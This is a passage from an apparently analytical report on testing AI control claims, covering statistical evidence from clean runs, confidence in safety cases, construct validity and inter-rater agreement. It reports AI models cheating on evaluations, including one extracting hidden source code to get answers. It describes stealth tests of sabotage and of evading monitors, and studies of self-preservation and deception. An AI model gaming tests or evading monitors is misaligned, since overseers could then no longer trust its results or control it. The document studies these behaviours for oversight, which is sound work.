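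Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest change that any single result could make within a fixed testing budget. The best possible result for showing safety is no failures, so the formula gives the ceiling for evidence of safety. Scoring the same responses differently afterwards cannot raise it.

The paper's example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. Suppose the system gives a harmful response either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A perfect score multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. An assessor who began with even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at 44%.

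For the coding agent, 29,956 clean runs multiply the odds that it breaches once in 10,000 runs (the limit), rather than once in 20,000, by 0.22. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the chance that the agent is at the limit falls from 50% to 18%. The test is better at separating agents whose breach rates are further apart. If the alternative is an agent that never commits a breach, the factor is 0.05, the same 5% that appears in the confidence level.

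Kaur calculates how many clean trials different conclusions require, with the acceptable rate always set at half the high one for the two columns about odds:

| High failure rate | To halve the odds of the high rate | To keep a system at the high rate from passing more than 5% of the time | To cut the odds to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
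| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The last column suits a regulator that starts with even odds that a system is safe and considers deploying an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator would want 92,097 clean runs from the coding agent, about three times as many as the company's criterion requires. This method gives assessors a reason for choosing a confidence level, which companies otherwise tend to set by convention. Assessors can still disagree about the initial odds and about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

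If a company can run at most 100,000 trials, even a perfect result cannot halve the odds that a system is unsafe when the failure rate being tested for is below about one in 72,000. Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger tests of such rare failures and rely on other evidence. Tests of common failures are more informative than some critics think. At a failure rate of one in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence of safety than a single harmful response is of danger.

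One breach in 29,956 runs fails the company's criterion, even though that result is more than twice as likely if the agent's breach rate is half the limit than if it is at the limit. The expected number of breaches is about one and a half at half the limit and three at the limit. The criterion is strict because it puts the burden of proof on the company, so an assessor should not treat a failure as proof that the agent is over the limit.

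A test can prove more with fewer trials if its results differ sharply between unsafe and acceptable systems. Kaur imagines a red team that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the red team fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to do the same, if unsafe systems fail one trial in 1,000 and acceptable ones fail one in 2,000. But if a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the system is acceptable, because the two success rates are so close.

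For the coding agent, the company could measure the red team's skill by asking it to attack a version of the controls that has a known weakness. Kaur recommends this comparison, called a positive control, and reports that developers almost never publish the result. The company would also have to count only independent trials. An expert who tries 100 attacks, choosing each one after seeing how the last went, has carried out one trial. A second trial would require another expert to start without knowing what the first had found.

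These calculations assume independent trials, a fixed definition of failure and two failure rates chosen in advance, and these assumptions are hard to check. Kaur's figures for the red teams are invented. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and accepts that adaptive methods might find rare failures faster than the formula allows. The paper is most useful for planning a test, because a company can calculate what a clean result would establish before paying for the runs.

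### Combining confidence across a safety case

A successful test supports only one claim in a safety case. The company also has to argue, for instance, that its logs record every breach and that the test tasks resemble real ones. Each of these claims may be wrong, so the company has to account for all of them when it states its confidence in the overall control claim.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between a claim about probability and confidence in that claim. If a forecaster who predicts sun has been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, not the weather. Similarly, "fewer than one breach in 10,000 runs" describes the agent, while confidence in the safety case describes how far an assessor should trust the argument for that claim.

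They applied two rules from Assurance 2.0 for combining confidence in the parts of the argument. The product rule multiplies the confidence levels together, which assumes that the parts are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubt in each part (90% confidence leaves 10% doubt) and subtracts the total from 100%. It does not require independence, but gives a more pessimistic result.

Their example is part of a safety case about hacking. It claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim rests on three others:

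- The developer detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- It updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- It takes the system offline within one day of finding that the main safety claim no longer holds.

Each of the three needs evidence and a claim that the evidence is trustworthy. One more claim justifies combining the three, which makes seven parts. With illustrative probabilities for the parts, the product rule gave an overall confidence of 0.2. The other rule gave zero because the doubts added up to more than one.

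Reaching 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, whichever rule the developer uses. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of these claims. A whole safety case has many more parts, and 95% may still be too low for a catastrophic risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how quickly confidence falls in a larger argument. Suppose each claim depends on four others, and an assessor has 99% confidence in each claim at the bottom. By the product rule, confidence is 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, about half at the third and less than a tenth at the fourth. The claim at the fourth level depends on 256 pieces of evidence.

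If applied literally, both rules would let a company raise its calculated confidence by leaving claims out. If it splits a vague claim into five specific ones and admits a little doubt about each, its calculated confidence may fall, even though the argument has become easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby let people adjust the result upwards when smaller steps have better justifications. This may correct the error, but assessors then have to agree on the size of the adjustment.

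The assumption of independence is also doubtful. One team, with one budget, might be responsible for detecting attacks, updating the safety case and taking the system offline. If that team is short of staff, all three may fail together. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the rules cannot account for the added support when two different lines of evidence back the same claim.

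Despite these problems, they propose using the calculations to decide which doubts to investigate first, which requires estimates only good enough to rank the doubts. In another example with invented numbers, resolving one doubt raises confidence in the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.85, while resolving another raises confidence in the shutdown claim from 0.8 to 0.9. Under the product rule, the first increases overall confidence by 42% and the second by 12.5%. A developer would also consider how much work each doubt would take to resolve and how likely it is to be correct.

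To make the starting probabilities more reproducible, the paper proposes using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' reasons. Assessors could then repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. But the models might make the same mistakes, especially if developers had trained them on similar data, so repeated agreement between them would not show that their probabilities were right.

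### The NASA review

Other safety engineers have tried more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a report for NASA, examines twelve of these methods. Most use Bayesian networks, which link uncertain claims by conditional probabilities, or Dempster-Shafer theory, which distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it.

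The researchers first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then altered it to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no worked example that the researchers could reproduce and the third had an example unsuitable for alteration.

One of their counterexamples concerns a system with 21 hazards. The safety case claims that engineers have eliminated 20 of them and made the last very unlikely. A technique based on Dempster-Shafer theory gives each piece of evidence three scores, for how far it is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. For each of the 20 hazards, the evidence that engineers eliminated it scores 0.8 for sufficiency, and the technique calculates 0.801 for the whole system.

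Graydon and Holloway then suppose that the evidence about one of those hazards is bad, so its sufficiency falls to 0.05 and its insufficiency rises to 0.9. An engineer would want to investigate before anyone used the system, but the score for the whole system falls only from 0.801 to 0.765. The technique still rates the argument as acceptable, because the good evidence about other hazards hides the bad evidence about this one.

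They next keep the bad evidence but describe 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. The system is the same, and so is what the engineers know about it. The score falls from 0.765 to 0.079, and the argument is no longer acceptable:

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency for the whole system | Uncertainty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence | 0.801 | 0.099 | Acceptable |
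| 21 hazards, bad evidence for one | 0.765 | 0.096 | Acceptable |
| The same bad evidence, with 19 hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.868 | Unacceptable |

A company could therefore change the verdict on its coding agent by listing "deletes data", "overwrites data" and "moves data" as three hazards instead of one. Analysts could also do this by accident, since there is no single correct way to divide up hazards.

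With another technique, when the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Someone who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

These examples show that a technique can give absurd answers, but not how often it does. Proponents could reply that their technique is still better on average than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept that this is possible but want evidence from experiments or historical records. The techniques' developers had provided little. One group compared its calculations with the judgements of 31 master's students, but used the same data to set up the technique and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but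 their agreement does not show that it would.

The review suggests three tests for any future technique. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. It should not give very different answers for different but acceptable arguments about the same system. Systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. Passing the first test is necessary but not enough, because a technique that always reported medium confidence would also pass. For the same reason, repeatable answers would not be enough to validate the language models that Barrett and colleagues propose as experts.

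### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques failed because they combined two tasks, judging whether an argument is sound and calculating how much confidence it deserves. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge whether an argument is sound, which requires strong enough evidence for every claim, and calculate a probability only if it is.

This procedure deals well with those two counterexamples. Bad evidence for one hazard would make the argument unsound, however many good results there were for other hazards. An assessor who doubted the list of hazards would attach a defeater, which somebody would have to answer.

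Merging hazards is harder to deal with. Suppose an assessor treats the scores in the NASA example as probabilities and applies the product rule to the 20 hazards with matching evidence, where one now scores 0.05 and the other 19 score 0.8 each. The result is about 0.0007. Merging those 19 into one hazard with a score of 0.8 raises the result to 0.04, more than 50 times as high. The assessor could avoid this by giving the merged hazard the combined confidence of its 19 parts, but the product rule has no criterion for when to do so. Judging soundness first does not help if both versions would be sound with good evidence.

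Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in May 2024 that they intended to try the NASA examples once their tools were ready. They also said the review found problems with all the proposed methods, although it found counterexamples to only nine of the twelve. They treat calculated confidence as a rough guide to the weak parts of an argument, mainly for less critical systems, and warn against relying on the absolute numbers.

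A strong argument can still reduce the amount of testing needed. In the simplest calculation, a system's failure rate is the probability that it has a dangerous fault multiplied by the rate at which it fails if it has one. Suppose the software company had good reason to be 90% confident that its permissions and monitoring made breaches impossible. It could then meet the limit of one in 10,000 by showing that the agent would commit fewer than one breach in 1,000 runs even if the controls had a fault. Showing this would take 2,995 clean runs instead of 29,956.

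Conservative Bayesian Inference, a more careful version of the calculation, uses a record of operation without failure. If prior confidence is above 90%, and the number of failure-free runs so far is more than a tenth of the number the company wants to predict, the chance of continuing without a critical failure is well above 90%. The coding agent is expected to make 50,000 runs over the next six months, so it would first need more than 5,000 failure-free runs. If it then completed the six months without failure, the longer record would support a prediction for a longer period.

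Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to explain how regulators can approve an aircraft after relatively few test flights. The reasoning may suit a coding agent less well, because replacing the model interrupts the record, and because a company can rarely claim that breaches are impossible when the agent needs broad permissions to do its work. The 90% is also hard to justify by calculation. The product rule gives less than 90% for an argument with eleven parts that each deserve 99% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect people to decide whether prior confidence is high enough by judging the safety case as a whole.

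## Whether the measurements stand for control

With enough drills, the software company can estimate how often its staff halt the agent in them. Running more drills does not show whether success in them amounts to control. That is a question of construct validity, which a test has if it measures the property named in the claim it supports.

The company can meet its halting criterion and still have poor control. The 60 seconds start at the alert, which the outside tester triggers in a drill. In a real incident, the company's monitoring has to raise the alert, and the drills never test the monitoring. If it raised an alert for only three in ten of the runs that staff ought to halt, the company could pass with a 99% success rate in drills and still stop fewer than a third of those runs in time.

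The limit on unauthorised actions has similar gaps. The tester finds breaches by checking the logs, and so misses any that the logs don't record. One listed breach is merging code without a recorded approval. If reviewers approve every change without reading it, the agent never commits this breach, even though nobody is auditing its work. An assessor can look for such gaps by asking how a company with poor control could still pass.

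### How studies of dangerous abilities scored

Research on AI agents has the same difficulty. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an agent escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself to other computers. They define loss of control as a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The studies therefore bear on how hard an agent might be to control, not on whether a particular company's staff could halt it.

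Three of the researchers separately graded each study on each property it covered, which made 25 pairs, and normally adopted the majority's grade. They considered three kinds of validity:

| Validity | What the raters asked | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the property clearly defined? Does the result agree with other measures of it? Could the test be measuring something else? | 7 | 15 | 3 |
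| Content | Does the test miss important aspects of the property? Do unrelated factors affect the result? | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | Are the models, tasks and conditions varied and realistic? Did the testers draw out the ability properly? Could the model have recognised the test? | 0 | 24 | 1 |

The same experiment can be a good test of one property and a doubtful test of another. An Anthropic study of 16 models received a "reasonable" grade for construct validity as evidence of agency, the ability to pursue goals independently, but only "proceed with caution" as evidence of self-preservation. In its scenarios, a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so a model that took the action may have been solving the problem the scenario posed rather than protecting itself. In tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, a model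 may recognise a public test only because it memorised the test during training.

Uuk and colleagues combined the grades by fixed rules. One "insufficient" grade made a study's evidence speculative. Two "reasonable" grades, with no "insufficient" ones, made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study found evidence against it. Everything else was "weakly" plausible or implausible. Only one of the 25 results received a "highly" rating, and it was evidence against situational awareness.

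Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations, not that the risk is unlikely. This judgment covers models released up to mid-2025 and depends on how strictly raters grade the evidence. They estimated that stricter raters would call the evidence speculative for six of the eight properties, compared with one under their own grades. More lenient raters could find agency and strategic deception highly plausible.

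No study earned a "reasonable" grade for external validity. Uuk and colleagues think a high grade may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers cannot test them under realistic conditions. An assessor who asks a developer for a more realistic test of such a property may be asking for a test that would be irresponsible to run.

### Weighing a result against a claim

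A validity grade gives an assessor reason to be careful with a result but doesn't measure how far the result should change anyone's mind. In confirmation theory, the likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Kaur calculates the same kind of factor for clean tests. A ratio of 1 means the result has no bearing on the claim, and higher ratios mean stronger support.

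The company's drills could support two claims. The narrow claim is that staff stop the agent within 60 seconds of an alert. The broad claim is that they would stop it in time during a real incident. With invented probabilities, an assessor who thought each claim as likely to be true as false would update as follows:

| Claim | Result | Chance of the result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the claim |
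|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Every drill succeeds | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| Broad | Every drill succeeds | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Broad | Staff stop every planted breach | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |

The 60% is the chance of a perfect drill record if the broad claim is false. Suppose that, if it is false, there is a two-in-three chance that the monitoring misses dangerous events, and otherwise staff respond too slowly. A company whose monitoring misses events would still pass every drill 90% of the time, because the tester supplies the alerts. Staff who respond too slowly would almost never pass every drill. The chance of a perfect record is therefore about two-thirds of 90%, or 60%.

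Running more drills would not raise the ratio above 1.5, because slow staff already fail almost every time and missing alerts have no effect on drills. The test in the last row would help more. The tester plants breaches in ordinary runs without triggering an alert themselves, so the monitoring and the staff both have to work.

### Moderate and weak support in the DeepMind review

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used this method on its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth and situational awareness. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two of the six reviewers judged how well the tests represented each ability, how clearly the model did badly on them, and whether doing badly meant that it would lack the ability in deployment. They chose from five categories, which ran from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

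| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests represent the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The best evidence came from two of the five stealth tests. In one, the model had to commit sabotage and remove the traces. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A very stealthy model should have done better than Gemini did. A third test, of long-term rule-breaking, was less informative because a model could also fail it by planning badly.

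Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were similar, in that the model had to realise it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model could fail these by giving up too soon or using its tools badly, even if it understood its situation. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up through memory or repeated use.

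Uuk and colleagues rated the same tests more highly. They called DeepMind's study of situational awareness the methodologically strongest in their assessment, and it was the only one to receive a "reasonable" grade for content validity, though one of the three raters had graded it lower. The two groups disagree about how much of situational awareness the tests cover. A safety case needs results that carry over to deployment, and both groups doubt that these do.

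The DeepMind reviewers did not publish likelihood ratios. They thought the probabilities would be highly subjective, and several tests overlapped, so multiplying their ratios would count some evidence twice. Their main doubts were about what the tests measured and whether the results applied in deployment, and better arithmetic would not resolve those doubts. The invented figures for the drills are also subjective. If an assessor changes the 60% to 30%, the likelihood ratio doubles to 3, and the company has no data to show which figure is right.

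The exercise made the two reviewers who did it examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful and recommended it only to reviewers with time to spare. The categories have no fixed boundaries, so a company and an assessor could disagree about whether some evidence is "weak" or "moderate". Separating the claim about the tests from the claim about deployment seems more useful than assigning these labels, and an assessor can do that without any theory of confirmation.

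### How the scoring rule can change a precise figure

A result reported to one decimal place still depends on decisions about what to count. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

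The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

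Any single way of treating cheating would affect some models more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that in CheatBench, a separate test by the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, so a strict rule would lower some models' scores far more than others'. The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

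The coding agent's criterion is open to the same problem. Suppose that in 40 of the 29,956 test runs, the agent finds the tester's checklist, reads it and then behaves perfectly. If the company counts those runs as clean, the agent passes. If it counts them as breaches, the breach rate is about one in 750, more than 13 times the limit. If it discards them, it is 40 clean runs short of the number it needs. The written criterion doesn't cover this case, so a company that decides after seeing the result can choose whether the agent passes. Before testing begins, the company should add a rule for how to count runs in which the agent exploits the test.

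### What tests of a model leave out

Some failures of control would not appear in any test of the model, because they involve the people and procedures around it. Carlucci and colleagues applied three hazard analysis techniques to a coding agent, and each technique found a different kind of such failure.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis examines written plans for gaps in who controls what. The researchers applied it to laws and to developers' published safety frameworks, and found four control tasks with no named owner:

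- keeping access policies up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk
- pausing or restricting the system
- reporting incidents

The documents identified somebody with authority to expand a deployment but nobody with authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned that authority internally without disclosing it, but an outside assessor could not confirm this.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis is a method for identifying how each action by a controller could become unsafe, for instance by coming too late. Carlucci and colleagues traced a late shutdown to two possible causes. Staff might know they need to stop the agent but have to wait for the company's decision procedure, or the warning might sit in a queue or get lost before it reaches them. The coding agent's halting drills would miss the second cause because the tester makes sure an alert arrives.

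The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks for ways in which ordinary work can weaken controls even if nothing breaks. It produced four patterns:

- **Drift.** Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that rarely catch anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken all the controls at once.
- **A new model.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, while its monitoring remains set up for the old one.
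- **Agent-written standards.** The agent writes more and more of the code, tests and documentation that people use to judge its later work, so its mistakes become part of the standard.
- **Anchoring.** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and checks whether the code matches the explanation without assessing it independently.

The coding agent's criterion deals with only part of this. A pass lapses when the company upgrades the agent, but drift can happen without an upgrade. The company could pass in January, add exceptions every week, and still hold a valid pass in June, even though its controls were much weaker.

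These findings are hypotheses about what could go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe anyone at work, so they could not confirm that any of the patterns occurs in practice. They used language models to suggest some scenarios, and they warn that the results may be incomplete. The functional resonance method assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it would not cover an agent that was trying to evade its monitors.

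### Using an imperfect measurement

Supporters of measurement can accept these criticisms and reply that an imperfect proxy is still useful if the company states how the proxy differs from control and checks the difference. For example, the company could disclose that its drills begin with an alert, and it could test the monitoring separately. If a tester plants 100 breaches in ordinary runs, the monitoring raises a prompt alert for 90 of them, and staff halt the agent in time after 99% of alerts, they would stop about 89% of similar incidents. That figure is much closer than 99% to what the control claim means, although real breaches may be harder to notice than planted ones.

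The company can also track its controls between tests. Carlucci and colleagues suggest recording how much of the agent's activity is monitored, how long staff take to act on an alert, how much code each reviewer has to check, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. Under their proposal, the company would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker. An assessor who saw a steady rise in exceptions would have a warning of drift long before the six-month pass expired.

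A proxy may also be good enough for one claim and too weak for another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. The data therefore support a claim about how fast scores are improving better than they support a claim that a particular model can handle 11-hour tasks. Even the trend needs careful interpretation, because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

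Scores can also differ from performance on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He cites OpenAI data in which the length of real research tasks its systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He attributes the overestimate partly to the use of tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. METR added more open-ended tasks in November, including one in which models designed new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

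The software company can similarly check whether its monitoring caught the breaches that staff later discovered by other means, and whether halts in real incidents took as long as halts in drills. Nobody can make this comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. Uuk and colleagues left out one standard kind of validity, agreement with an established measure, because no such measure exists for the properties they studied. For claims about those properties, a developer can describe how its tests differ from the real danger, but an assessor cannot yet check how large the difference is.

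## How agreement among assessors is measured

When a measurement captures control only partly, an assessor has to judge whether it is good enough, and two competent assessors may disagree. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which assessors reach the same verdicts when they judge the same items independently. If agreement is low, a company's result depends on which assessor it gets.

Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 control claims, taken from the safety cases of several coding agents. Their invented verdicts are:

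| | Second assessor: sufficient | Second assessor: insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: sufficient | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First assessor: insufficient | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The assessors agree on 92 claims, so their raw agreement is 0.92. But both nearly always say "sufficient", so they would usually agree whatever the claims were. If each had ignored the evidence and called a random 94% of the claims sufficient, they would still have agreed on about 89. *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, calls raw agreement "clearly inadequate" because it doesn't account for chance.

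### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for two assessors who sort items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each assessor gives each verdict. Both assessors say "sufficient" 94% of the time and "insufficient" 6% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

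Kappa depends heavily on the mix of verdicts. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Both said yes for 52 of those eyes and no for one, which gave a kappa of 0.18. Rearranging the data so that they agreed on 27 yeses and 26 noes raised kappa to 0.77, with raw agreement unchanged. If the two assessors of control claims had agreed on 46 sufficient and 46 insufficient claims, their kappa would have been 0.84.

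An assessor therefore shouldn't compare kappa from a set of mostly strong claims with kappa from a set with many weak ones. A company could also raise kappa by adding claims that any two assessors would reject.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks kappa overestimates chance agreement when one verdict dominates. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposes an alternative called AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently.

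Gwet assumes that assessors agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some of the items. A guess matches the other verdict half the time. If assessors guessed on every item, their verdicts would split evenly, so Gwet treats a lopsided split as a sign that they guessed less. If *q* is the average share of "sufficient" verdicts, the estimated share of items with a guess is 4*q*(1 − *q*), and chance agreement is half of that:

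chance agreement = 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113

AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. Agreement on the same 100 pairs of verdicts looks poor by kappa and excellent by AC1 because the estimate of chance agreement is 89% under kappa and 11% under AC1.

AC1 changes less than kappa when the share of failures changes, so it is easier to compare between safety cases. But two assessors who ignored the evidence and called a random 94% of claims sufficient would still have an expected AC1 of about 0.87. In Gwet's model, an assessor who isn't guessing is also always right, so two such assessors never disagree. This assumption doesn't suit a vague term, because two assessors who are both certain may still disagree about whether a four-minute halt is quick enough.

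AC1 can be high even when raters never agree that a trait is absent, as one of Gwet's own examples shows. Two raters classified 125 people as having or not having a trait. They agreed that 118 had it, and for each of the other seven, one rater said the trait was present and the other said it was absent. AC1 for these data is 0.94. A statistic closely related to kappa is slightly negative, which Gwet considers paradoxical given that the raters agreed 94% of the time. If "absent" meant "this control has failed", the negative result would be a useful warning that the raters never agreed on a failure.

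### Agreement on the failures

An assessor who worries about missed failures can calculate agreement on the "insufficient" verdicts alone. This is called specific agreement:

specific agreement = 2 × both insufficient / (2 × both insufficient + splits) = 4 / (4 + 8) = 0.33

For only 4 of the 12 "insufficient" verdicts (0.33) did the other assessor give the same verdict on the same claim, compared with 180 of the 188 "sufficient" verdicts (0.96).

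| Verdicts on 100 claims | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two assessors | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Two assessors who ignore the evidence (expected values) | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Agreement on 46 sufficient and 46 insufficient claims | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

For the coding agent, a false alarm might lead to a week of extra testing, but a missed failure might let harmful code reach customers. The company therefore needs to know whether one of these assessors, working alone, would catch a bad claim. Of the six claims that the first assessor would fail, the second would pass four. Raw agreement and AC1 barely reflect this because they depend mostly on the 90 claims that both assessors passed.

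Specific agreement doesn't show which assessor is right. If all ten claims that either assessor failed were really inadequate, each assessor missed four failures. If only the two that both failed were inadequate, each raised four false alarms. Both may also have missed failures among the other 90 claims. The company can reduce the risk of a missed failure by investigating every claim that either assessor fails, which here means ten claims instead of the six that each assessor failed.

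### Grades, several assessors and probabilities

Assessors often use ordered grades, and ordinary kappa treats a disagreement of one grade as seriously as a disagreement of two. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance

Weighted kappa often weights each disagreement by the square of how many grades apart the verdicts are. Suppose the assessors divide "sufficient" into "strong" and "adequate". Of the 90 claims that both passed, they both call 50 "strong" and 20 "adequate". They disagree on the other 20, with each assessor giving the higher grade on 10. Weighted kappa is 0.62 if the passing verdict on the eight claims where only one assessor said "insufficient" was always "adequate", and 0.28 if it was always "strong".

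The assessors still disagree about whether the same eight claims pass, and kappa for pass or fail is still 0.29. The higher figure therefore shouldn't reassure a company that cares whether a claim passes. A study that uses grades should report agreement on pass or fail separately.

Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two assessors and claims that some of them did not rate. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

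alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Observed disagreement comes from comparing ratings of the same claim, and expected disagreement from pairing all the ratings regardless of claim. For the two assessors, observed disagreement is 0.080 and expected disagreement is 0.113, so alpha is 0.29. A third assessor might have time for only half the claims, made up of 45 that the other two passed, one that they failed and four on which they split. If the third assessor agrees with them on the first 46 and says "insufficient" on two of the four splits, alpha, which uses all 250 ratings, rises to 0.43.

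A claim with only one rating drops out of the calculation, because there is nothing to compare it with. The result can be misleading if assessors decline to rate the hardest claims. This problem affected *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which used two panels of language models to grade the engineering of AI agents. The panels mostly agreed where both gave a rating, but differences in what they left unrated could still change an agent's overall level.

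Alpha also depends on the type of scale the assessors use. Krippendorff's example has four observers, 12 items and seven missing ratings. Alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as points on a scale with equal intervals. These differences can move a result across a cut-off, so the company should choose the scale type before anyone sees the ratings.

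For scores or probabilities, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. One version, which measures whether assessors give the same numbers, is:

intraclass correlation = variance between claims / (variance between claims + variance between assessors + remaining variance)

Suppose two assessors estimate the probability that each claim is true. Differences between claims contribute a variance of 225 (a standard deviation of 15 percentage points). The second assessor's estimates average ten points lower than the first's, which adds 50 to the variance, and unexplained differences add another 100. The intraclass correlation is 225/(225 + 50 + 100), or 0.60. If the claims were nearly all equally convincing, with a variance of 25, the correlation would fall to 0.14, even though the assessors disagreed just as much as before.

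Very small probabilities need a logarithmic scale. Without it, the disagreement between estimates of one in 100 and one in ten million would barely affect the calculation, because they differ by only about one percentage point.

### The customary cut-offs

Researchers often describe a kappa with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, list them as follows:

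| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | Poor |
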